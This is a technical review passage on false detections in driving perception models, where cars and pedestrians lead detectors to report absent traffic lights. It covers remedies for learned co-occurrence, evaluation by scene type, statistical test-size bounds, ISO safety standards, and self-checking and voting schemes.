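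*DASH* includes a similar experiment on general pictures. For each object, the researchers trained PaliGemma to answer "no" on 200 pictures that had misled it and "yes" on 400 pictures that contained the object. Its accuracy on DASH-B, their set of misleading pictures, rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, and it also recognised more of the objects that were present. Its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and it did a little worse at describing pictures and answering other questions. The training pictures included look-alikes as well as things that often appear with the object, so the gain may have little to do with association.

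Adding random pictures of cars without traffic lights would achieve little, because BDD100K already has many pictures with cars and no labelled light. The useful pictures are those without a light in which the detector still reports one. Erasing the lights from pictures of ordinary junctions, as in the retraining experiments by Shetty and colleagues, could supply more. A person has to check every picture, because an overlooked light in a "no light" picture would train the detector to ignore real lights.

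### Weighting rare combinations

A team that cannot collect more pictures can give the rare ones more weight. For a classifier, the weighted training penalty is

penalty = −w [t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

Here t is 1 if the picture contains the object and 0 otherwise, p is the probability the model gives, and w is the weight. Setting w to 10 has roughly the same effect as including the picture ten times. To reduce false traffic lights, the team would raise w for pictures that have cars and pedestrians but no traffic light (t = 0). This takes almost no extra computation, but it adds no new streets, so the model may memorise the few it has.

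Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, compared weighting with several other remedies on COCO pictures. They warned that a classifier might report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave, but they mainly tested whether it could recognise an object without its usual companion. To find the pairs most in need of a remedy, they calculated

bias(b, c) = average score for *b* when *c* is present ÷ average score for *b* when *c* is absent

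Both averages cover only pictures that contain *b*. The ratio for cars and roads was 1.94, so the classifier gave cars nearly twice the score, on average, when the picture also contained a road. The researchers chose the 20 classes with the highest ratios, each with its strongest companion. Traffic lights were not among these classes, and people appeared only as companions.

Their first new method uses *class activation maps*, which show the parts of a picture that raise the score for a class. It penalises overlap between the maps for an object and for the object that often appears with it, so that the score for "skateboard" depends less on the pixels of the person riding it. A second penalty keeps each map close to the original one, because otherwise the maps could move off both objects.

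Their second method, feature splitting, divides the numbers that the classifier computes from a picture into two halves, x₁ and x₂. The score for a class is

score = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

When a training picture shows skis without a person, the method replaces x₂ with a recent average and leaves w₂ unchanged. The classifier therefore has to use the first half to learn what skis look like on their own. On all other pictures the method trains both halves, so the classifier can still use context. The method also gives the rare pictures without the companion object a weight of √(pictures with the companion ÷ pictures without it), with a minimum of 3. The training set had 2,180 pictures of skis with a person and 29 without, so the weight was about 8.7.

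In *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), Kim, Zhang and colleagues at Princeton rebuilt the experiments from scratch. The table shows the mean average precision for the 20 classes in both studies.

| Training | Without companion, 2020 | With companion, 2020 | Without companion, 2021 | With companion, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Weight of 10 for rare pictures | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
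| Pictures with both objects removed | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |
| Penalty for reporting the absent companion | 23.8 | 66.1 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| Less overlap between maps | 26.4 | 64.9 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |

In 2020, simple weighting helped most with objects on their own, but it lowered the score by about five points when the companion was there. Feature splitting achieved most of the gain with almost no such loss. Kim and colleagues found that it worked only with its weights; without them it scored 23.6, slightly below standard training. They also found no gain on a dataset of animal attributes, where Singh and colleagues had reported a small one. Feature splitting made each pass through the COCO training pictures take about 3% longer, but it does not slow the finished classifier.

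The average combines classes with very different results. For skis without a person, feature splitting raised the score from 2.8 to 27.0, but the test had only nine such pictures. For buses without a road, the score rose from 40.7 to 43.9, and for cars without a road it barely changed (36.7 and 36.6).

None of these scores measures the rate of false reports. The test for skis without a person also included every picture without skis, many of which show people. The score could therefore rise because the classifier recognised lone skis more often, or because it stopped reporting skis beside people who had none. The penalty for reporting an absent companion object, such as a person in a picture of skis alone, comes closest to a remedy for false reports. But both studies measured only how well the classifier found the skis, so they do not show whether it reported fewer absent people.

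### CausalVAD

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) applied a remedy for learned associations to a complete driving model. It treats co-occurrence, such as that of pedestrians with strollers or traffic lights with crosswalks, as the effect of a *confounder*, a hidden common cause. A type of scene, such as a junction, makes both a crosswalk and a traffic light more likely, and the model learns to use one as evidence for the other.

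Their method builds on VAD, a model that finds objects and map elements, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path. They draw its steps as a causal graph, in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

- camera pictures → overhead view of the scene
- overhead view → objects, and map elements such as lane dividers
- objects → object classes; map elements → map classes
- objects and map elements → motion of other road users
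- motion of other road users and map elements → the car's path

A confounder Z affects both an object's features S and its class Y, which creates a second link between them, written S ← Z → Y. Confounding can also affect planning. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the model may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one.

An ordinary model learns the probability of a class given the features, which averages over the contexts *z* in which those features usually appear:

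P(Y | S = s) = Σ_z P(Y | s, z) P(z | s)

The *backdoor adjustment*, a formula from the theory of causal inference, weights each context by how common it is overall:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | s, z) P(z)

The term "do" means that S is set from outside, so it carries no information about the context. Suppose a vague shape is a traffic light 80% of the time near a crosswalk and 20% of the time elsewhere. If 70% of such shapes appear near crosswalks, the ordinary probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If only 10% of all places are near a crosswalk, the adjusted probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. (These numbers are invented.)

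A driving model has no list of contexts to add up, so Tang and colleagues approximate the formula:

1. They run a trained VAD model on all the training data and save its features for objects, map elements and other road users.
2. A clustering program groups similar features and averages each group. This gives 10 prototypes for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for other road users, which then stay fixed.
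3. For each object, the new model compares its features with every object prototype. As in the detector that adds context on purpose, an attention formula turns the similarities into weights a_k that add up to 1.
4. It estimates the effect of context on each class *c* as b_c = Σ_k a_k B_kc, where B is a learned table.
5. It subtracts this estimate from the class score: new score = old score − λ_c b_c. The model learns a separate λ_c for each class. Map elements go through the same steps with their own prototypes.
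6. A second module subtracts an estimate of context from the features used to predict motion and plan the path. A learned gate controls how much it subtracts.
7. They train the whole model again from scratch.

Tang and colleagues describe this as an approximation, not a proof that the model has found true causes. One weakness is that the method keeps the original VAD's training penalty. The numbers in B can be positive or negative, so the model could learn to add evidence from context instead of removing it, if that improved its answers on the training data. The ten object prototypes may also represent the ten object classes rather than their surroundings.

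The table compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD that it builds on. The first four measures come from nuScenes, where the model only proposes a path for each recorded scene and the researchers compare that path with the human driver's. In the simulator Bench2Drive, the model controls the car.

| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
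| Collision rate of planned paths | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Mean average precision, objects | 27.37 | 30.46 |
| Mean average precision, map elements | 48.62 | 50.97 |
| Driving score in Bench2Drive | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Success rate in Bench2Drive | 14.18% | 19.42% |
| Time per frame | 179 ms | 185 ms |

These are clear gains with 4% more parameters and 3% more time per frame, but a team would have to retrain its model from scratch. The class-score correction, the part aimed at co-occurring objects, reduced the collision rate to 0.26% on its own. The second module alone reduced it to 0.19%.

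The experiments measured planning quality and average precision, not false detections. Tang and colleagues take the better detection scores as confirmation that the method removes errors caused by context, but average precision also rises when a detector finds more real objects. They did not test the model on scenes where an object is absent but the things that usually appear with it are present. They could not have tested their example of traffic lights and crosswalks on this data, because the model's map classes were lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries, not traffic lights.

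### Fine-tuning on look-alikes

*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published reduction in false detections on a detector trained for driving. Its method was designed to stop detectors from assigning unfamiliar objects to familiar classes, rather than to weaken links between objects. The starting point was a YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K.

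A language model suggested kinds of object that resemble the detector's classes but do not belong to them, and the researchers checked its suggestions. They collected about 2,000 pictures of these objects from Caltech 256, a general collection, and used another detector to remove any pictures that contained a real member of the classes. They then trained the YOLO detector for 20 more passes on its original data and the new pictures, treating everything in the new pictures as background:

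penalty = penalty on original pictures + λ × penalty on look-alike pictures

The weight λ controls how strongly the look-alikes affect the training. The researchers also added a filter that discards a detection if its features are too far from those of its nearest neighbours among known examples.

They tested the result on two sets of about 1,000 pictures each, one with objects similar to the detector's classes and one with less similar objects or none. No picture contained an object from the detector's classes, so every detection was false.

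| Detector | False reports, similar objects | False reports, less similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 708 | 641 |
| Original with filter | 297 | 290 |
| Fine-tuned | 145 | 136 |
| Fine-tuned with filter | 78 | 83 |

Fine-tuning and the filter together reduced the total from 1,349 to 161, or by 88%. Fine-tuning alone achieved 79%.

This does not show that the method removed a link between objects. The test pictures contained no cars, pedestrians or traffic lights, so these objects could not have caused any of the false detections. A detector could pass this test and still report a traffic light on a wall whenever there are pedestrians nearby. To adapt the method, a team could replace the look-alikes with pictures of busy streets without traffic lights. Only the traffic-light class should count as absent in these pictures, because treating everything in them as background would teach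 the detector to ignore the cars and people too.

Fine-tuning reduced mean average precision on ordinary road pictures by about one point. The harm to detection is probably greater than this drop suggests, because average precision depends on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning lowered every score equally, average precision would stay the same, but more real objects would fall below the reporting threshold. The filter also removes some correct detections, since the researchers set it to discard 5% of detections on ordinary pictures, where most detections are correct.

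He and colleagues also found errors in a test set that earlier studies had used. Of its 1,852 pictures, 104 contained objects from the detector's classes, although the set was supposed to have none. About 13% of the detections in the set (13.8% for the BDD100K detector) were real objects that the test had counted as false detections.

### Judging a remedy on both kinds of error

Context helps a detector most with small, distant or partly hidden objects. Training that weakens the use of context may therefore prevent false detections of traffic lights at unsignalled crossings but also delay the detection of real lights far ahead.

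Raising the threshold needs no retraining but has the same drawback. Wullrich and colleagues raised theirs from almost zero to 0.70 for cones and panels and 0.75 for barriers, which brought precision close to 100%. But the share of objects detected fell from about 90% to 75% for barriers, and by a similar amount for one type of panel. Most of the missed objects were far away, and the car would probably have detected them as it came closer.

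A retrained detector should have to outperform the old detector run at a higher threshold. Suppose the old detector misses 10% of traffic lights and falsely reports one in 5% of busy streets without lights, while the retrained detector misses 18% and makes false reports in 2%. If raising the old detector's threshold would also give 18% and 2%, retraining was no better than raising the threshold. To check, the team can adjust both thresholds until the detectors miss the same share of lights, then compare their false report rates.

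That comparison should use separate groups of pictures, because an average could hide a loss in one of them.

| Cars and pedestrians | Traffic light | What to count | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | False reports | The link is still there |
| Present | Present | Missed lights | The detector has lost useful context |
| Absent | Present | Missed lights | The detector still needs the companions |
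| Absent | Absent | False reports | The errors have another cause, such as look-alikes |

In the two groups with lights, the team should count small and partly hidden lights separately from large, clear ones. Large, clear lights are easy to detect without context, so if they make up most of the test, a remedy that worsens detection of the others will appear to do no harm.

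## Deciding before release whether false reports are rare enough

No remedy removes every false report, so a developer has to decide how many are acceptable and show that the system stays below that number. A single error rate averaged over ordinary street pictures is not enough to show this.

### A test on streets in Boston

The most relevant recent study, *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas et al., September 2026), proposes a test for vision-language models to pass before they go into a car. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried the test on three models with 1,000 daytime pictures from nuScenes, all taken in Boston by the front camera.

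The models had to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian and traffic light, with the colour of each light. If a picture had two cars, they had to write "car" twice. The prompt told the models to leave out anything that was not on the road, including pedestrians on sidewalks, but to list every traffic light whose colour they could distinguish. Two people each labelled half the pictures by the same rules and then checked each other's labels.

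A program compared each model's list, L, with the ground truth, G, and treated synonyms as equal:

error rate = (|L \ G| + |G \ L|) ÷ |G ∪ L|

The error rate is the number of entries found only in the model's list or only in the ground truth, divided by the number of entries in both lists combined, with matching ones counted once. Suppose a picture shows two cars and a red light, and the model lists three cars and a green light. The extra car and the green light are false reports, the red light is a miss, and the error rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

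| Measure | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a perfect list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Objects falsely reported | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Objects missed | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

The Friedman test, which compares models on the same pictures, showed that differences this large were very unlikely to be due to chance. All three models missed more objects than they falsely reported. GPT-4.5-preview had the best overall score but made 64% more false reports than GPT-4o, so a developer who chose a model by its average error rate would have ended up with more false reports.

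The study gives no rates for individual kinds of object, so it does not show how often a model reported a traffic light on a street without one. Its formula counts an extra car in a row of parked cars, a light with the wrong colour, and a real pedestrian on the sidewalk all as false reports. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues do not discuss objects that commonly appear together or test whether such associations caused any of the errors.

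The models are also old by late 2026, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-4.5-preview in early 2025. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer multimodal models invented very few objects when describing general pictures. But the 2026 models that Luo and colleagues tested still often reported a part that an editor had erased, so a low rate of false reports on ordinary pictures does not guarantee a low rate on misleading ones.

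The Boston pictures could supply the missing comparison because the new labels add traffic lights to the original nuScenes boxes for cars and pedestrians, including people on sidewalks. An analyst could select the pictures without a traffic light and compare false traffic-light detections on busy and quiet streets. Someone would have to recheck the apparent errors, because the new labels leave out lights whose colour the annotators could not distinguish.

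### Separate rates for busy and quiet streets

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the model falsely reported a traffic light in 10% of the busy frames without one, but in only 0.44% of all frames without one.

A developer should therefore report at least two rates for each kind of object:

r₁ = false reports in pictures with the usual companions but not the object ÷ all such pictures

r₀ = false reports in pictures with neither ÷ all such pictures

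Both calculations exclude pictures that contain the object. A model cannot falsely report a traffic light as present in a picture that contains one, so including these pictures would lower the rates.

An object-removal test is needed to show whether a learned association causes a gap between r₁ and r₀, but the high rate matters for the release decision whatever its cause.

The two rates also let a developer estimate the average for a new place. If q is the share of scenes without a light that have cars and pedestrians, then

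average rate = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀

Suppose r₁ is 2% and r₀ is 0.1%. In a test set where q is 5%, the average false-report rate is about 0.2%. In a town with many unsignalled crossings, where q is 40%, it is about 0.9%. If the limit were 0.3%, the detector would pass on the test set but exceed the limit in the town.

### How many scenes are enough

A test with no false reports does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false reports in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

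p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 1,000 scenes, the limit is about 0.3%. A car that passes 50 such scenes a day could still make 0.15 false reports a day, or about one a week. A fleet of 1,000 such cars could make 150 a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that.

The limit rises quickly if the test finds any errors.

| False reports in 1,000 scenes | Upper limit on the true rate |
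|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 1.05% |

To show that a car makes less than one false report a year at 50 scenes a day, a developer would need about 55,000 test scenes without an error. This count includes only busy streets with cars and pedestrians but no traffic light. If 50 of 1,000 test scenes are of this kind, a perfect result shows only that the false report rate on such streets is below about 6%.

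Small tests can also reject good detectors. A detector with a true rate of 0.1%, a third of the 0.3% limit, has a 63% chance of making at least one false report in 1,000 scenes and failing. If the team retrains and retests until a version passes, it may approve a poor one. A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.3% passes a test of 1,000 new scenes 5% of the time, so if the team tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same scenes is worse, because the team may fix the detector's errors on those streets without improving it elsewhere.

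The calculation also requires independent scenes, but successive video frames are not. At 10 frames per second, 1,000 frames cover 100 seconds of driving, in which a car may pass only one or two crossings. If the detector handles the first frame of a crossing correctly, it will probably handle the next 50 correctly too, so those frames add little evidence.

A common correction estimates how many independent scenes the frames are worth:

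effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) ρ]

Here m is the number of frames from each scene and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 frames from 50 scenes are equivalent to about 62 independent frames. Finding no false reports then limits the rate to about 5%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 frames were independent.

*BetterCheck*, an earlier study by the Gothenburg group (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), tested three VLMs on 500 pictures from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of American driving data, and reported no false detections of vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. If the pictures were independent, the upper limit on the rate of false detections would be 0.6%. But they came from only 20 drives of about 20 seconds each, and counting each drive once raises the limit to 14%.

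Their explanation for the zero is also doubtful. They reason that the models could not have found a pedestrian whom the careful human annotators had overlooked. But a model can report someone who isn't there even when the labels are good, and good labels make that error easier to count.

Errors caused by context tend to recur at the same places, so it is safest to count them by place. A developer could count each crossing once, and record a failure if the detector reports a false light there in enough frames to pass the tracker. For drivers, a rate of one false report a week might mean that one commuter encounters a false light every morning while another never does.

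### What the safety standards ask for

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization guide this decision. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The older ISO 26262 series covers faults such as a failed circuit or a software bug. A false traffic light caused by a learned association falls under ISO 21448, because the camera and the detector are working as designed.

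In outline, ISO 21448 asks a developer to:

1. Specify what the function should do and under what conditions.
2. Identify the hazards and set an *acceptance criterion*, which defines how much risk is reasonable.
3. Look for weaknesses in the system and the conditions that trigger them.
4. Change the system or restrict its use if the risk is too high.
5. Test it in scenarios known to be hazardous, and evaluate the risk from unknown ones.
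6. Judge from the evidence whether to release it, and watch for problems once it is on the road.

A *triggering condition* is a specific condition in a driving scenario that starts a chain of events leading to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the system misidentify the sign. The weakness it exposes, such as inaccurate perception, is a *performance insufficiency*.

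A developer could record a link between cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in the same terms.

| Term in ISO 21448 | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The car approaches an unsignalled crossing at 50 km/h, with another car close behind |
| Triggering condition | Parked cars and people at the crossing, with no traffic light |
| Performance insufficiency | The detector gives traffic-light boxes higher scores when cars and people are present |
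| Output insufficiency | The detector reports a red light on a wall |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes hard without a reason |
| Possible harm | A collision from behind |
| Acceptance criterion | No more than a stated number of such stops per year |
| Validation target | No false light at a stated number of different crossings |

ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until a developer has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. For a learned association, this takes two kinds of evidence. Removing the cars and people from a scene can show that they help to produce the false traffic-light detection, and testing the whole vehicle can show that the false detection makes it brake.

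The *validation target* is a value a developer uses to argue that the system meets the acceptance criterion. ISO's examples use letters instead of numbers, such as no hazardous behaviour in Y hours, so the developer has to justify the figure. Suppose the criterion is less than one unnecessary stop per car per year, and a car passes 50 relevant scenes a day. If every false light causes a stop, the target is the 55,000 scenes calculated above. If only one in ten false lights causes a stop, about 5,500 scenes are enough, but the developer then needs evidence for that ratio.

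The newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. It asks for an *assurance argument*, a structured case that the AI in a particular project is safe enough, with evidence for each step. According to ISO (2024), AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document focuses on machine learning, but according to ISO it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

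ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on analysing the safety of datasets, testing AI components, collecting data from the road and approving a retrained model. A developer could use the dataset analysis to record how many training and test pictures show cars and pedestrians without a traffic light. If there are few such pictures, an average error rate would be weak evidence in the assurance argument.

ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised". ISO/PAS 8800 reached that stage on 10 February 2026.

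### A model that reviews its own answer

A developer may hope to release a model with a known weakness and catch the errors while the car is driving. One method is to ask a VLM the same question several times and compare the answers. *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to traffic pictures. The VLM describes a picture several times, and a language model then checks whether the other descriptions support each sentence of the first one. The software removes sentences with too little support.

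The checking step compares descriptions with each other without using the picture, so it measures whether the model is consistent, not whether it is right. Suppose the first description mentions a traffic light that isn't there, and the check keeps that sentence if at least three of four further descriptions also mention the light. If the error is a random slip that occurs in 10% of descriptions, the check keeps the sentence 0.4% of the time. If the cars and pedestrians in the picture make the model mention a light in 90% of its descriptions, the check keeps it 95% of the time. The method is therefore better at removing random errors than errors caused by a strong association.

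In *BetterCheck*, where each model checked its own descriptions, 59% of GPT-4o's wrong sentences and 75% of LLaVA's passed the check. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain because the published percentages imply only about 22 wrong sentences. The check also removed 9% of GPT-4o's correct sentences and 11% of LLaVA's. LLaVA often reported fire hydrants and parking meters that were not there. Both are common beside parked cars, so a learned association with cars could plausibly explain these errors, but Mahawatta Dona and colleagues did not test this explanation.

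The Boston study tested a similar check with a different model as the judge. LLaVA listed the objects in each picture five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four lists supported the first. GPT-4o accepted only 62 of the 1,000 lists, and 57 of those were correct by the study's count. A car that relied on this check would have had no usable list for 94% of the pictures.

It is unclear how many of the rejected lists were wrong. The check implies that 690 of LLaVA's lists were correct, but in the main results its list was perfect for only 78 pictures. Either the two parts of the study used different standards or one of them contains an error. The models also took an average of six seconds to respond, and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

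### Several models voting

Another option is to run several models and accept only what most of them report. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models falsely reports a traffic light in 5% of busy scenes without one. With independent errors, at least two of them would be wrong in only 0.7% of these scenes. If instead all three are wrong together in 4% of scenes, and each errs independently in about 1% of the rest, each model's error rate is still about 5%. But the majority is then wrong in 4.0% of scenes, so voting removes only a fifth of the errors.

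Models can share an association because they learned from similar pictures, use the same image encoder or contain related language models. Even models with completely different designs may learn the same association if traffic lights appear with cars and pedestrians in most street pictures.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured this overlap on general pictures. Models from the same family made such similar errors that 17 VLMs from 8 families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the test, voting gave the wrong answer although the best single model was right. Voting within each family first, and then between families, raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. This prevents a large family from outvoting the others, but it cannot help when every family makes the same mistake.

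The same pattern appears in text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not show which one.

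Voting can still be useful. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to find invented content in VLM answers about general pictures. Several VLMs, each trained to find these errors, voted on which characters in the text were wrong, and the entry ranked first in three of four languages. This training may make the models less likely to repeat the errors.

### Choosing the most typical caption

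Exact voting is difficult with free text, because two correct captions rarely use the same words. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, developed an alternative in November 2025 that ranks captions by how well they fit with the others:

1. Three small VLMs write captions for the same picture.
2. A language model turns each caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The lists form the rows of a table, M.
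3. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few patterns that account for at least 95% of the variation in M, and rebuilds the table from those patterns alone. The result is R.
4. The score of caption *i* is the size of what the patterns leave out: hᵢ = √( Σₖ (Mᵢₖ − Rᵢₖ)² ).
5. The software chooses the caption with the lowest score.

They tested this on 300 nuScenes pictures, which they shrank to about 400 by 300 pixels to provoke more errors.

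| Method | Chosen captions without invented content | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one caption | 71–80% | not given |
| One model, ten captions ranked | 73–81% | not given |
| Three models revising their captions in a debate | 79–82% | 1.72–2.56 s |
| Three models, captions ranked | 87% | 0.84 s |

The improvement came mostly from combining different models, since ranking ten captions from one model added only 1 to 7 percentage points. The method is also faster than debate, but it takes 0.84 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres.

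The score measures agreement, so it has the same weakness as a vote. Long and colleagues acknowledge that neither ranking nor debate can correct a false object that all the models report. Ranking could even penalize a correct caption. If most captions mention a false traffic light, a caption without the light differs from the rest and may get a higher score.

Ranking can also discard a real object that only one model detected. In one published example, only one of ten captions mentioned a traffic light, and it ranked second. The top-ranked caption mentioned only parked cars, a person and light traffic. The test would not penalise such an omission, because it counted invented content but not missed objects. The caption "There are cars" could therefore count as a success on a street with a red light.

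A developer who adds any of these checks should therefore test the complete system on pictures with cars and pedestrians but no traffic light. Suppose a detector makes a false report in 2% of these pictures and the check misses 10% of false reports overall. The complete system's rate on these pictures may be much higher than 0.2%, the product of the two figures, because if the check shares the detector's association, it may miss most of the false reports in them. The developer should also count the real lights that the check removes.
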